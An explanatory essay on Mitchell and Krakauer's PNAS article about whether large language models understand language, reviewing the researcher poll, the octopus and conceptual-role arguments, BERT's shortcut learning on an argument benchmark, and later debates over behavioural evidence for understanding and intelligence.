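# Mitchell and Krakauer's "The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models"

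## What the paper is and the question it asks

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) is a five-page article by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Mitchell and Krakauer examine whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, understand language "in any humanlike sense". They include understanding the physical and social situations that language describes, so a model that understands a sentence about a stolen car should have some grasp of cars, owners and theft. A system could handle language well in some way of its own and still not understand it in a humanlike sense.

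Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether large language models understand language. They report that experts disagree sharply. They argue that the available tests cannot settle the question, because researchers designed most of them for people, and a machine may score well in a different way than a person would. They also allow that machines may understand in a nonhuman way, which scientists would need new methods to describe.

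### What a large language model is

A language model is a statistical model of text. Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, defined such models by their purpose of predicting text accurately. The large ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM has 540 billion.

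Training sets those numbers. A program takes a passage from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and hides part of it. Say the passage runs "the judge sentenced the thief to two years in", and the hidden word is "prison". The network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the program scores the result with a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true word:

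loss = −log p(true word)

The loss is about 0.1 if "prison" got a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it got 1%. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next passage. *Language Models: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2024) describes choosing the parameters this way as "minimizing a loss function". Researchers call the method self-supervised learning because the text supplies its own answers, so no person has to label anything.

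Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about courts into the network. It learns any it has because they help lower the loss. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the trained network as a complex statistical model of how words and phrases correlate. This is uncontroversial as an account of the training, but it already favors one side of the debate about what the finished network contains. A network that reliably predicts "prison" may have learned something about judges and thieves, or only which words tend to appear together. Mitchell and Krakauer concede that the inner workings are largely opaque, even to the people who build the systems.

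The network can write text by predicting a word, appending it to the passage, and repeating. Developers usually train the model further. They may tune it for one task or for dialogue, or train it to give users what they intend to ask for. Futrell uses the term "base models" only for models without this extra training.

The systems the paper discusses now belong to an early generation. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in words missing from the middle of a sentence and is small by later standards. GPT-3 followed in 2020. LaMDA is a Google model with additional training on dialogue, and PaLM was Google's largest model at the time. The paper mentions ChatGPT once, in passing, and does not mention GPT-4 or the later models that developers trained to reason at length before answering.

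### An argued survey

PNAS published the article as a Perspective, a format for essays that take a view of a field. Mitchell, a computer scientist, and Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and then the institute's president, collected no data of their own and worked from 85 references. These include journal papers and newspaper essays, but also Substack posts and a couple of tweets, since much of the debate took place on social media.

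"We really wanted to report on what people are talking about," Mitchell said in the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the paper. But the paper is not neutral, since Mitchell and Krakauer themselves write that LLMs of the day lacked the conceptual understanding that people bring to language. In the same announcement, Krakauer compared the models to a library and an abacus, and warned that "we cannot confuse having this tool with having an understanding". Some later readers treat the paper as plainly sceptical. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) cites it among works that count a reliance on surface patterns as evidence against understanding. That is a fair reading of the middle pages but less fair to the last ones, where Mitchell and Krakauer consider that statistical prediction on a vast scale might deserve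 to be called understanding after all.

PNAS received the manuscript on 12 October 2022, accepted it on 14 February 2023 and published it on 21 March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven weeks after the submission, so Mitchell and Krakauer wrote their first version before the public had used a chatbot of this kind and must have added the mention of ChatGPT during revision.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, handled the manuscript as editor, and the article quotes him twice. In one passage he compares the arrival of LLMs to that of a space alien who could suddenly talk to us "in an eerily human way". In the other he takes the disagreement among experts as a sign that ideas drawn from natural intelligence are no longer enough. Mitchell and Krakauer base their closing call for a broader science of intelligence on that second remark, so their editor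 had already published a view close to their conclusion. This does not affect whether their arguments are sound.

### The consensus that broke, and why it matters

According to Mitchell and Krakauer, AI researchers generally agreed "until quite recently" that their systems did not understand the data they processed in the way people do. Face recognition software could match a face without understanding that faces belong to bodies or that people communicate through expressions. Translation programs did not understand the sentences they translated. Self-driving systems did not understand the glances pedestrians and drivers use to settle who goes first. This lack of understanding showed in the systems' brittleness. They made unpredictable errors and failed when conditions differed from those in their training.

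Mitchell and Krakauer give little evidence that the consensus existed, citing only an article that Mitchell published in 2019. They may well be right about the general mood, but it had gone by 2020. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and several described the years from 2020 to 2022 as something close to a civil war. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University spoke of the "understanding wars". The linguist Emily Bender, a leading sceptic, recalled endless arguments on Twitter with people who insisted that the models understood.

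Using GPT-3 swayed some of the doubters. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, told Quanta Magazine that he had repeatedly tried to expose it with logic questions, then had to admit to his group that it was "much more than a party trick". Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the topics of his recent doctoral students' dissertations and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. These experiences don't show that GPT-3 understood anything, but they explain why people reopened a question that most of the field had considered closed.

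Mitchell and Krakauer insist that the question matters in practice, because how far and in what way machines understand the world affects how far people can trust them to drive cars, diagnose diseases, care for the elderly and teach children. They state this link between understanding and trust more than they argue for it. An obvious objection is that trust requires only a track record, since people trust an autopilot without asking whether it understands flight. Mitchell and Krakauer could best answer this by drawing on their remarks about brittleness. A track record covers only the sorts of situation that have already come up. If a system has been relying on features that merely tend to accompany the right answers, its record doesn't show how it will do when they no longer accompany them, which happens all the time on roads, in hospital wards and in classrooms. On this view, understanding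 matters because it would be a reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations. The paper doesn't discuss whether it is the only such reason.

### How divided the researchers were

To show how deep the disagreement went, Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* put some thirty contentious statements to people in the field in May and June of that year. One was that "some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ...". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 480 people responded, of whom 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

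The percentages are correct, but they are not percentages of all 480 people who completed the survey. Michael and colleagues restricted their results to the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years, and from those they left out anyone who declined to take a side. The 327 were about 5% of the researchers who met the publication criterion.

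More importantly, respondents were judging whether a model could understand language in some "non-trivial" sense, given as much data and computing power as it needs. Someone who thought that GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree. Mitchell and Krakauer make this clear with the words "ever, in principle", but readers who meet the 51% elsewhere can easily mistake it for a verdict on the models of 2022. "Non-trivial" also does not mean the same as "humanlike", the word in Mitchell and Krakauer's own question, and a respondent might well have accepted that models could have non-trivial understanding but not humanlike understanding. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Many complained that this made the questions harder, though only 3 to 5% rejected any of them as ill-posed. Some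 of the split must therefore come from disagreement about how to use the word "understand".

The poll is also doubtful evidence of the "stark divisions" for which Mitchell and Krakauer cite it. Respondents chose among four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", and were told to pick a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly. The 51% combines weak and strong agreement, so many respondents could be near the middle despite the even split. Michael and colleagues looked for camps in the data and found that people who agreed with this statement also tended to see recent progress as a step towards artificial general intelligence, and to doubt that the field needed explicit linguistic structure. But the correlations were moderate (0.42 and −0.38), and the researchers cautioned against sorting individuals into two groups.

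Agreement varied by gender and region. Among men, 58% agreed, compared with 37% of women. In the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional society. Reducing their weight to 35%, and leaving everyone else's answers as they were, would lower overall agreement to roughly 45%. This correction is crude, because the society's members are not the same population as its active authors, but it suggests that it matters little whether the original figure was above or below 50%.

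Two other statements in the same poll deserve as much attention as the one Mitchell and Krakauer quote. Agreement rose to 67% when the hypothetical model could also learn from images or from sensors and movement, so a fair number of the doubters objected to training on text alone rather than to machine understanding as such. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure, even in principle, how much a model understands, so the field leaned towards Mitchell and Krakauer's position that the usual tests are not enough.

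The poll closed five months before ChatGPT came out. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in the conference version of their paper, already suggested that views might have changed. No later poll appears to have repeated the statement. The closest is a survey by Højer and colleagues. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked 303 researchers from language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and related fields what they meant by "intelligence" and which ingredients of it the LLMs of the day lacked. Only 36% selected language understanding as lacking, which Højer and colleagues found surprising and interpreted as a change since 2022.

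The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 statement was about what some model could do, while the later question was about existing systems. Respondents who left a box unticked also weren't necessarily crediting the models with that ability. In the same list, 47% didn't tick "embodiment", even though ChatGPT has no body. Højer and colleagues suspect that researchers hesitate to state flatly what current systems cannot do. Whatever respondents thought about the models' language abilities, about 71% declined to call current systems intelligent. The number of researchers willing to call LLMs intelligent fell between the numbers for ants and amoebas.

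Still, the direction seems right, and it fits what some linguists now say in print. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to commentators, calls it hard to maintain that the leading commercial models "do not understand language at all", even for someone who thinks the models understand it differently from humans.

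## The case that language models understand and the case that they do not

The two camps disagree most deeply about whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, the question in the 2022 poll. If models cannot learn meaning from text alone, a text-only model's test scores are not evidence that it understands. Even if they can, researchers still need a way to tell whether a particular model has done so. Mitchell and Krakauer describe both camps briefly, mostly by quoting other people's essays, several of which are more moderate than the quotations suggest.

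### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagined an octopus that learns to use words such as "coconut" correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land. It could not pick out a coconut from a heap of objects, because nothing it overheard connected the word to the thing. More eavesdropping would only teach it more about which words occur together. The argument concerns the kind of training rather than the amount, so making a model larger does not answer it.

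Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that the octopus story assumes, rather than proves, that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although none could exist. They also understand "postage stamp", and would accept a stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or one that ants made out of pheromones, though nobody learned the word by surveying all these cases. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to others, such as payment, letter and delivery, so a model that has learned those relations has learned part of the meaning.

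Text could reveal them, Piantadosi and Hill argue, because human concepts produced the text, so a learner can work backwards from it, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a result from the mathematics of dynamical systems, that a record of one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. The analogy shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from text, but it doesn't show that text is rich enough. More direct support comes from a study they cite in which a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours lie close to which.

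Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, made a similar case with the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows something of what the word means, while someone who has only read about shehnai players at a wedding knows less about the object but more about its place in the culture. If meaning is a network of connections like these, Manning wrote, "there can be no doubt" that language models learn meanings, though often very incomplete ones. Mitchell and Krakauer present him as seeing LLMs as an early sign of human-level AI, but he reported "a sense of optimism" about systems with "a degree of general intelligence" and predicted that they would probably continue to lack a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning.

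Piantadosi and Hill's evidence falls short of what conceptual role theory requires. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to what follows from what and to how concepts combine, whereas much of their evidence concerns which words a model represents as similar. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and maintains that even "and", the easiest case, is "devoid of meaning" when an LLM outputs it. Many conceptual role theorists hold that "and" gets its meaning from simple rules of inference, such as the rule that "A" follows from "A and B".

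*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes another reply to the octopus argument to Mandelkern and Linzen, who accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker must establish it alone. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the long-dead mathematician Peano, without perceiving them, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. An LLM trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in the same way. The octopus would still fail to find the coconut, but that doesn't show that its word refers to nothing, since many people who can talk about elms could not find one in a wood.

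### What language leaves out

Jacob Browning, a philosopher at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue in *AI and the limits of language* that language itself limits what a model can understand. They say words suit discrete objects and the relations between them, but are bad at conveying irregular shapes, motion or the movements needed to surf a wave. People fill the gaps from what they have seen and done, which a text-only model cannot do. A model may therefore be able to explain long division but not do it.

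Mitchell and Krakauer quote the harshest lines of Browning and LeCun's essay, including the claim that a system trained on language alone would not approximate human intelligence by "the heat death of the universe". They leave out its concession that learning to predict words "brings with it some genuine understanding". Browning and LeCun reason that a puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a system that regularly predicts the right ones must pick up some of the skill of solving puzzles. They compare such a system to a student who repeats a professor's jargon. They think that the models understand a little about everything, which puts them closer to Manning than to Bender and Koller. Parts of their case are now out of date. They said that the systems of 2022 could remember roughly a paragraph, and their main argument doesn't cover models that also learn from images and sound.

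The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik would drop the question. In a July 2022 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, she called intelligence and agency "the wrong categories" for LLMs and compared the models to writing, print, libraries and search engines, all of which are "cultural technologies" for passing on information. We don't ask whether a library understands its books. Mitchell and Krakauer extend her remark to understanding, which she did not name in that passage.

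Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the case against understanding with the word "tickle". People know what a tickle is because they have bodies. Understanding the word means connecting it with a sensation, but an LLM can connect it only with other words. It is hard to deny that the model lacks something, but less clear how much. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek and that she knew two kinds of red, one of warm blood and one of hate. She lacked something that sighted people have, yet few would say that she did not understand colour words at all. But she could connect them with touch, smell and feeling, and a text-only model has none of these. The argument is also much weaker for words such as "felony" or "monopoly", which have no particular feel.

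### Conversations and the Eliza effect

Keller's remarks appear in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research who was impressed by his conversations with LaMDA. He argues that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Teachers find out whether students understand something by questioning them. If a model passes the same questioning, he says, anyone who calls its understanding fake should name a test that would distinguish it from real understanding.

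In one conversation he described a woman, Alice, who leaves her glasses in a drawer. While she is out, Bob hides them under a sofa cushion. LaMDA replied that Alice would look in the drawer first, which requires distinguishing what she believes from what is true. In another conversation he said that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle. When he said that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA took "it" to mean the violin. The two sentences have the same grammar, so LaMDA needed some information about which objects break. He adds that no document on the web described these mishaps, which weakens the comparison with a library. The story about Alice is weaker evidence, because psychologists have tested children with this story since the 1980s and the training text probably contained many versions of it.

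Sceptics reply that people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a very simple chatbot, ELIZA, and people came to believe it understood them. The Eliza effect is the tendency to credit a machine with understanding and agency at the faintest hint of humanlike language or behaviour. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that it is easy to project emotions onto something that can talk. He describes LaMDA's professed fondness for Crete as "bullshitting" and warns that some of its replies are nonsense.

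The effect is a good reason to give little weight to anyone's impression of a conversation. But it isn't evidence that the machine lacks understanding, since people would be just as impressed by a machine that did understand. It also doesn't cast doubt on the answer about the violin, which is correct whatever the listener feels. That answer is weak evidence, though, because it is a single example picked by an enthusiast.

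### Test scores, and what BERT had learned

Benchmarks test a system on thousands of items with a fixed scoring method, rather than on a few chosen exchanges. Mitchell and Krakauer discuss two, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) and its successor SuperGLUE, each a collection of tasks. In textual entailment, the system decides whether one sentence follows from another. In "words in context", it decides whether a word such as "bank" means the same in two sentences. Other items are yes/no questions. Synced (2019) reported that in July 2019 more than half of the ten best systems on GLUE were built on BERT. GPT-3 later did surprisingly well on such tasks, and PaLM often matched or beat people.

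Mitchell and Krakauer object that giving a test a name like "reading comprehension" presupposes that a system needs understanding to do well on it. As evidence, they cite another benchmark, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two statements, one of which links the reason to the claim. In their example, the claim is that felons should be allowed to vote, and the reason is that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The first is correct because the car thief's case supports the claim only if he is a felon.

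The task seemed hard to solve with shortcuts. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) tested several simple systems and concluded that nobody could solve it "by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) then reported that BERT scored 77%, against 79.8% for people without training in the task and 91% for people with it. The 77% was the best of 20 runs, and the median was 71%. "Near-human" is therefore a generous description, but the score was still far higher than one would expect from a model that had only 1,210 training items and no obvious source for the knowledge they required.

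Niven and Kao looked for words that predicted the correct answer. The best was "not", which appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of items. In those items, the statement containing it was correct 61% of the time, though in the felons example this cue gives the wrong answer. Choosing the statement with "not" whenever only one contained it, and guessing otherwise, would give a score of about 57% on the whole dataset, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", also helped predict the answer.

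To measure the combined effect of the cues, they retrained BERT on items with the claim and the reason removed. Without these there is no argument to understand, so a solver that ignored the cues could only guess.

| What BERT was given | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Claim, reason and both statements | 77% |
| Reason and both statements | 75% |
| Claim and both statements | 73% |
| Both statements only | 71% |
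| Complete items, altered dataset | 53% |

The last row comes from a corrected version of the test. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim reversed, so that the other statement became the right one. One original item claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it, and the right statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The copy claims that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to Google. With the copies added, every word appeared equally often in right and wrong statements, and BERT's average fell to 50%, the same as chance.

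Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for these training runs, but it doesn't rule out that BERT could have learned more from items without the cues. Training reinforces whatever lowers the loss, and here using the cues lowered it. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a system answers items correctly by using accidental correlations in the data instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. Because BERT is such an early model, the experiment is a historical example of how a test score can be misleading, and it can't be used to judge how well today's models follow an argument.

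### What a high score can prove

Mitchell and Krakauer draw a general argument from this case:

1. A system can score well on a test of understanding by exploiting correlations in the test items.
2. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters can pick up correlations much subtler than "not", so any such test may contain some that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding.
3. A high score therefore does not prove humanlike understanding.

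BERT is enough to establish that a model can score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer also suggest, as a conjecture, that many other shortcuts remain undetected. Niven and Kao's data give this some support, since BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did and had learned when to use other cues instead. It follows that a benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model understands.

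The existence of a shortcut to a high score doesn't show that the models lack understanding. A model that understood the arguments would also score well, and a particular model may not have used the shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer's doubts about LLMs rest on a separate account of human concepts.

The second step is also hard to limit. If BERT had kept its 77% on the altered items, a sceptic could have said that subtler correlations had survived the repair, and could say the same after the next repair. Niven and Kao do something like this in a footnote. When they trained BERT on altered items as well, it scored above chance again, and they attributed this to further cues. They may well have been right, but if this explanation is available in advance for every success, no behaviour can ever count in favour of understanding, while every failure counts against it. Mitchell and Krakauer cannot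 want to go that far, because they go on to ask for new kinds of benchmarks.

It is more sensible to ask how much a score should change someone's mind:

odds after the test = odds before × P(high score | understanding) / P(high score | no understanding)

If, to use invented figures, a model with understanding would get the high score 90% of the time and a model relying on shortcuts would get it 80% of the time, the score multiplies the odds of understanding by only about 1.1. If a control like Niven and Kao's cuts the shortcut model's chance to 5%, the same score multiplies the odds by 18. Shortcuts weaken behavioural evidence, sometimes to almost nothing, but careful test design can restore much of its strength.

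### The argument from behaviour in 2026

The same dispute resumed in *Nature* in 2026, when models were far more capable. In a Comment, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his University of California San Diego colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that LLMs already have general intelligence. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson, who described the piece for the university. Their claim was about intelligence rather than understanding, but like Agüera y Arcas they argued from behaviour.

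Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text alone. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The next tier is expert performance, including olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two. The second tier is more convincing because the Turing test is the most vulnerable to the Eliza effect, while an olympiad solution is right or wrong regardless of how human its author seems. Expert-level results are strong evidence against Manning's prediction about logical reasoning.

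Those who think LLMs understand answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. His example shows that a mind can do without most movement once it has formed. But Hawking had walked, handled things and talked for some twenty years before his illness, so his example doesn't show that a mind can form from text.

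In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus answers that benchmark success "does not entail general intelligence". This applies Mitchell and Krakauer's third step to intelligence. Marcus's claim is true, but entailment is a stricter standard than anyone applies to people, whose intelligence we also infer from what they do.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his colleagues treat humans and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box. The concept of intelligence comes from the human case, and nobody has another explanation of how people think. But engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical optimization of word prediction. In his view, this principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to understanding.

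This is partly right, because developers train LLMs on human writing, so humanlike output is weaker evidence of a humanlike mind than it would be from a system that had never seen any. But the principle Vannacci cites describes the training, not the computations the trained network uses to solve a new problem, and Piantadosi and Hill had already argued that nobody can infer those from the training objective. He also asks for evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". No computer program could meet that standard, since a complete account of its mechanism accounts for everything it does. People would fail it too if neuroscience were complete. The mathematician Max Newman, whom Agüera y Arcas cites, compared this reasoning to looking so closely at the mosaics of Ravenna that one sees only coloured stones and cement, and concluding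 that they are not pictures.

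## Different modes of understanding, and how other researchers answered

Shortcut learning shows that a high score can mislead, but not what a model would need in order to understand. For that, Mitchell and Krakauer turn to people. They admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, but they think it rests on concepts, which they describe as internal mental models of categories, situations and events in the outside world, and of one's own inner states and "self".

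### Concepts and compression

A concept in this sense includes knowledge of causes and belongs to a hierarchy of related concepts. Someone with the concept of theft knows that theft is a kind of crime and that it deprives an owner of something. They can therefore predict that the owner of a stolen car will be angry, see what car theft has in common with plagiarism, and work out that there would have been no crime if the owner had lent the car. They can also explain all this to a child. Mitchell and Krakauer add the ability to test ideas by intervening, as when a child takes the battery out of a toy to find out whether the toy needs it. In their view, the LLMs of the time lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest ones. The models had the formal linguistic competence to write fluent, grammatical text, but not the functional competence to use language robustly in the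 real world.

Cognitive scientists disagree about how much conceptual knowledge is innate, and how far concepts depend on the body, on language and on culture. Mitchell and Krakauer mention these disputes and set them aside, but the one about the body affects whether language models can understand. If having a concept means re-enacting past perceptions and movements in the brain, as some psychologists hold, then a model trained only on text cannot have any, but it might be able to learn concepts from text if having them means knowing how things relate and what causes what.

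Their example of how human understanding grows is the history of planetary astronomy. Ptolemy had each planet move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one, and he fitted the sizes and speeds separately for each planet. Kepler gave each planet a single ellipse and found one rule for all of them, that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Newton explained the rule by gravity. For a circular orbit of radius r, the Sun's pull on a planet of mass m must equal the force needed to keep the planet on its circle:

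GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T², and therefore T² = (4π²/GM) r³

Here M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Kepler's rule follows in one step, and so do results that his rule could not give. For example, if the Sun had twice its mass, a planet at the Earth's distance would orbit in about 258 days. Epicycles, by contrast, explain little, because an astronomer who adds enough of them can reproduce almost any regular path. Mitchell and Krakauer take this growing compression as typical of human understanding, which needs little data, uses small models and makes causes clear. They think that people, unlike machines, have a strong innate drive towards this kind of understanding.

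They also draw a parallel with quantum mechanics, which critics have long said lets physicists calculate without conceptual understanding. Physicists can compute the colours of light that hydrogen emits to many decimal places and still disagree about what happens during a measurement. A system might likewise produce the right words without grasping why they are right.

The two examples from physics don't fit together as neatly as Mitchell and Krakauer suggest. Quantum mechanics is compact and predicts what would happen in experiments nobody has run, so it has most of what they admire in Newton's theory. It lacks only an intuitive mechanism, and Leibniz complained that Newton's gravity lacked one too, because it acted across empty space and Newton wouldn't say how. Compactness, causal prediction and intuitive mechanism therefore don't always occur together. A machine might have one without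 the others, which makes it hard to draw a single line between humanlike understanding and mere statistics.

### Three questions and a zoo

Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate to three questions:

1. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in LLMs, because they associate words only with other words, while people associate words with physical, social and mental experience?
2. Do LLMs form something like human concepts even without physical experience, and do larger models form better ones?
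3. If they form no such concepts, could their vast systems of correlations still do the same work as human understanding, or make possible kinds of reasoning that people cannot reach?

Gopnik's comparison of LLMs to libraries suggests that asking whether an LLM understands is a category error, like asking what colour a number is. If so, no experiment can settle the question. Experiments could show whether LLMs form concepts, provided that researchers can agree on what a concept inside a network would look like.

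On the last question, Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious" or the solutions "shortcuts". That depends on how widely the correlations hold. The word "not" was a shortcut for BERT because it stopped predicting the answer once Niven and Kao rewrote the items. A correlation that held in every situation anyone cared about would not be a shortcut. The question also treats concepts and correlations as alternatives, which they may not be. Newton's law accounts for a huge number of correlations between observations, and a network trained to predict well might store something similar because doing so is an efficient way to predict.

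The paper ends by allowing that success through correlation on an unprecedented scale "could be considered a novel form of 'understanding'". Mitchell and Krakauer give two DeepMind systems as examples. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Experts in both fields have described the systems as having an "alien" form of intuition. AI may thus have created new modes of understanding, "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts", each suited to different problems.

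Neither AlphaZero nor AlphaFold is a language model, and AlphaZero is an awkward example of success by correlation. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, so it has an exact model of the game, which it uses to search through possible continuations before it moves. AlphaFold fits better because it learned from a large collection of known protein structures. The examples do show that a machine can surpass people at a task by a method people don't use. Whether that method should be called "understanding" is a separate question, and Mitchell and Krakauer keep the word in quotation marks.

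### From the draft to the interviews

This openness grew during revision. In the draft they posted on 14 October 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer asked about compressed "theories" and about "competence without comprehension", a phrase they credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that means doing something well without grasping why it works. In the published version, they asked about concepts and added the possibility that the models' behaviour is "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" rather than competence without comprehension. They also changed their call for a "new science of intelligence" to a call for an extended one.

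The change from theories to concepts makes the standard slightly easier to meet, since a small child has a concept of a dog but nothing most people would call a theory of dogs. The new possibility matters more, because in the published version a model that did everything a person can do, but by correlation, might count as understanding in its own way. With Dennett's phrase alone, it would count as competent and uncomprehending.

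Mitchell and Krakauer both sounded more sceptical in public than in their paper. Six days after it came out, Krakauer answered "Yes and no" when Nautilus asked him the title question of *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We’re Saying?* (2023). He distinguished two kinds of understanding. One is coordination, as when you ask for the spoon and I pass it, so you can say I understood you. Constructive understanding is more demanding. If I teach you some calculus, you can use it on a problem I haven't told you about. He thought language models coordinate with us but "probably" do not understand constructively. He said a system can outperform us without being intelligent, just as a car moves faster than a person without running faster.

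Krakauer also contrasted what he called the "megamony" of machine learning with the parsimony of science, which explains as much as possible with as little as possible. When people hear that a trolley is rolling downhill towards a cat, they picture the scene and ask about friction and wheels. He said that GPT-4 "doesn't have a physics model", though one might be hidden in its data, and that it would make one up if asked which model it had used.

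His calculus test is good because a machine can pass or fail it. The answer by that test has changed, since the olympiad gold medals, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026) also cite in *Understanding Large Language Models*, required LLMs to apply what they had learned to new problems. His remark about physics is less well supported. The paper calls the inner workings of these networks largely opaque, so nobody could have known in March 2023 that GPT-4 contained no model of physics.

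Mitchell told the Santa Fe Institute that "our embodiment is fundamental to our intelligence" and that LLMs "have the appearance of understanding but do not have experiences". The second remark is an argument against LLMs' understanding only if understanding requires experience, which the paper leaves open. She also said that the debate needs "a new vocabulary", and several researchers tried to supply one in their replies.

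### Understanding as a useful description

Readers have classified the paper differently. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares how brains and LLMs read and write, counts it among "balanced surveys" that catalogue modes of understanding rather than give a yes-or-no answer. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, list it with Bender and Koller, Marcus and other critics. They cite it with a 2022 date, so they may have been responding to a version without the passage on nonhuman understanding.

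Van Dijk and colleagues attribute to Mitchell and Krakauer a weak form of the claim that LLMs only predict the next word. Like Piantadosi and Hill, they answer that knowing a network's training goal is not enough to know what it computes. To complete "The capital city of the Netherlands is", a model can represent "of the Netherlands" as a unit that modifies "the capital city", and it probably represents the country and Amsterdam as related, though nobody trained it to do either. They conclude only that "next-word prediction" is a poor description of what happens inside the model, not that the model really understands the sentence. This is a fair reply to Mitchell and Krakauer's phrase about a statistical model of how words correlate, but Mitchell and Krakauer had themselves asked whether such a model might contain concepts.

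They also question the evidence that LLMs have formal competence without functional competence. Some people who have lost much of their language to brain damage can still compose music or solve logic puzzles, so psychologists can test their thinking separately from their language. Researchers usually have to test a language model's thinking through language, so when the model fails, they can't easily tell whether the wording or the reasoning caused the failure.

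Van Dijk and colleagues then propose to stop asking about "real" understanding. Nobody can observe another person's mental states, but we attribute them because doing so is useful. If a woman runs towards a bus stop, we suppose she wants to catch the bus and can predict that she will wave to the driver. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On this pragmatic view, it is reasonable to say that an LLM understands a request when saying so helps people predict what it will do. Attributing understanding to a Mars rover would be less helpful, because engineers can predict its behaviour better with physics. Scientists may have their own reasons to avoid such talk, for instance if it fits badly with neuroscientific accounts of mental states.

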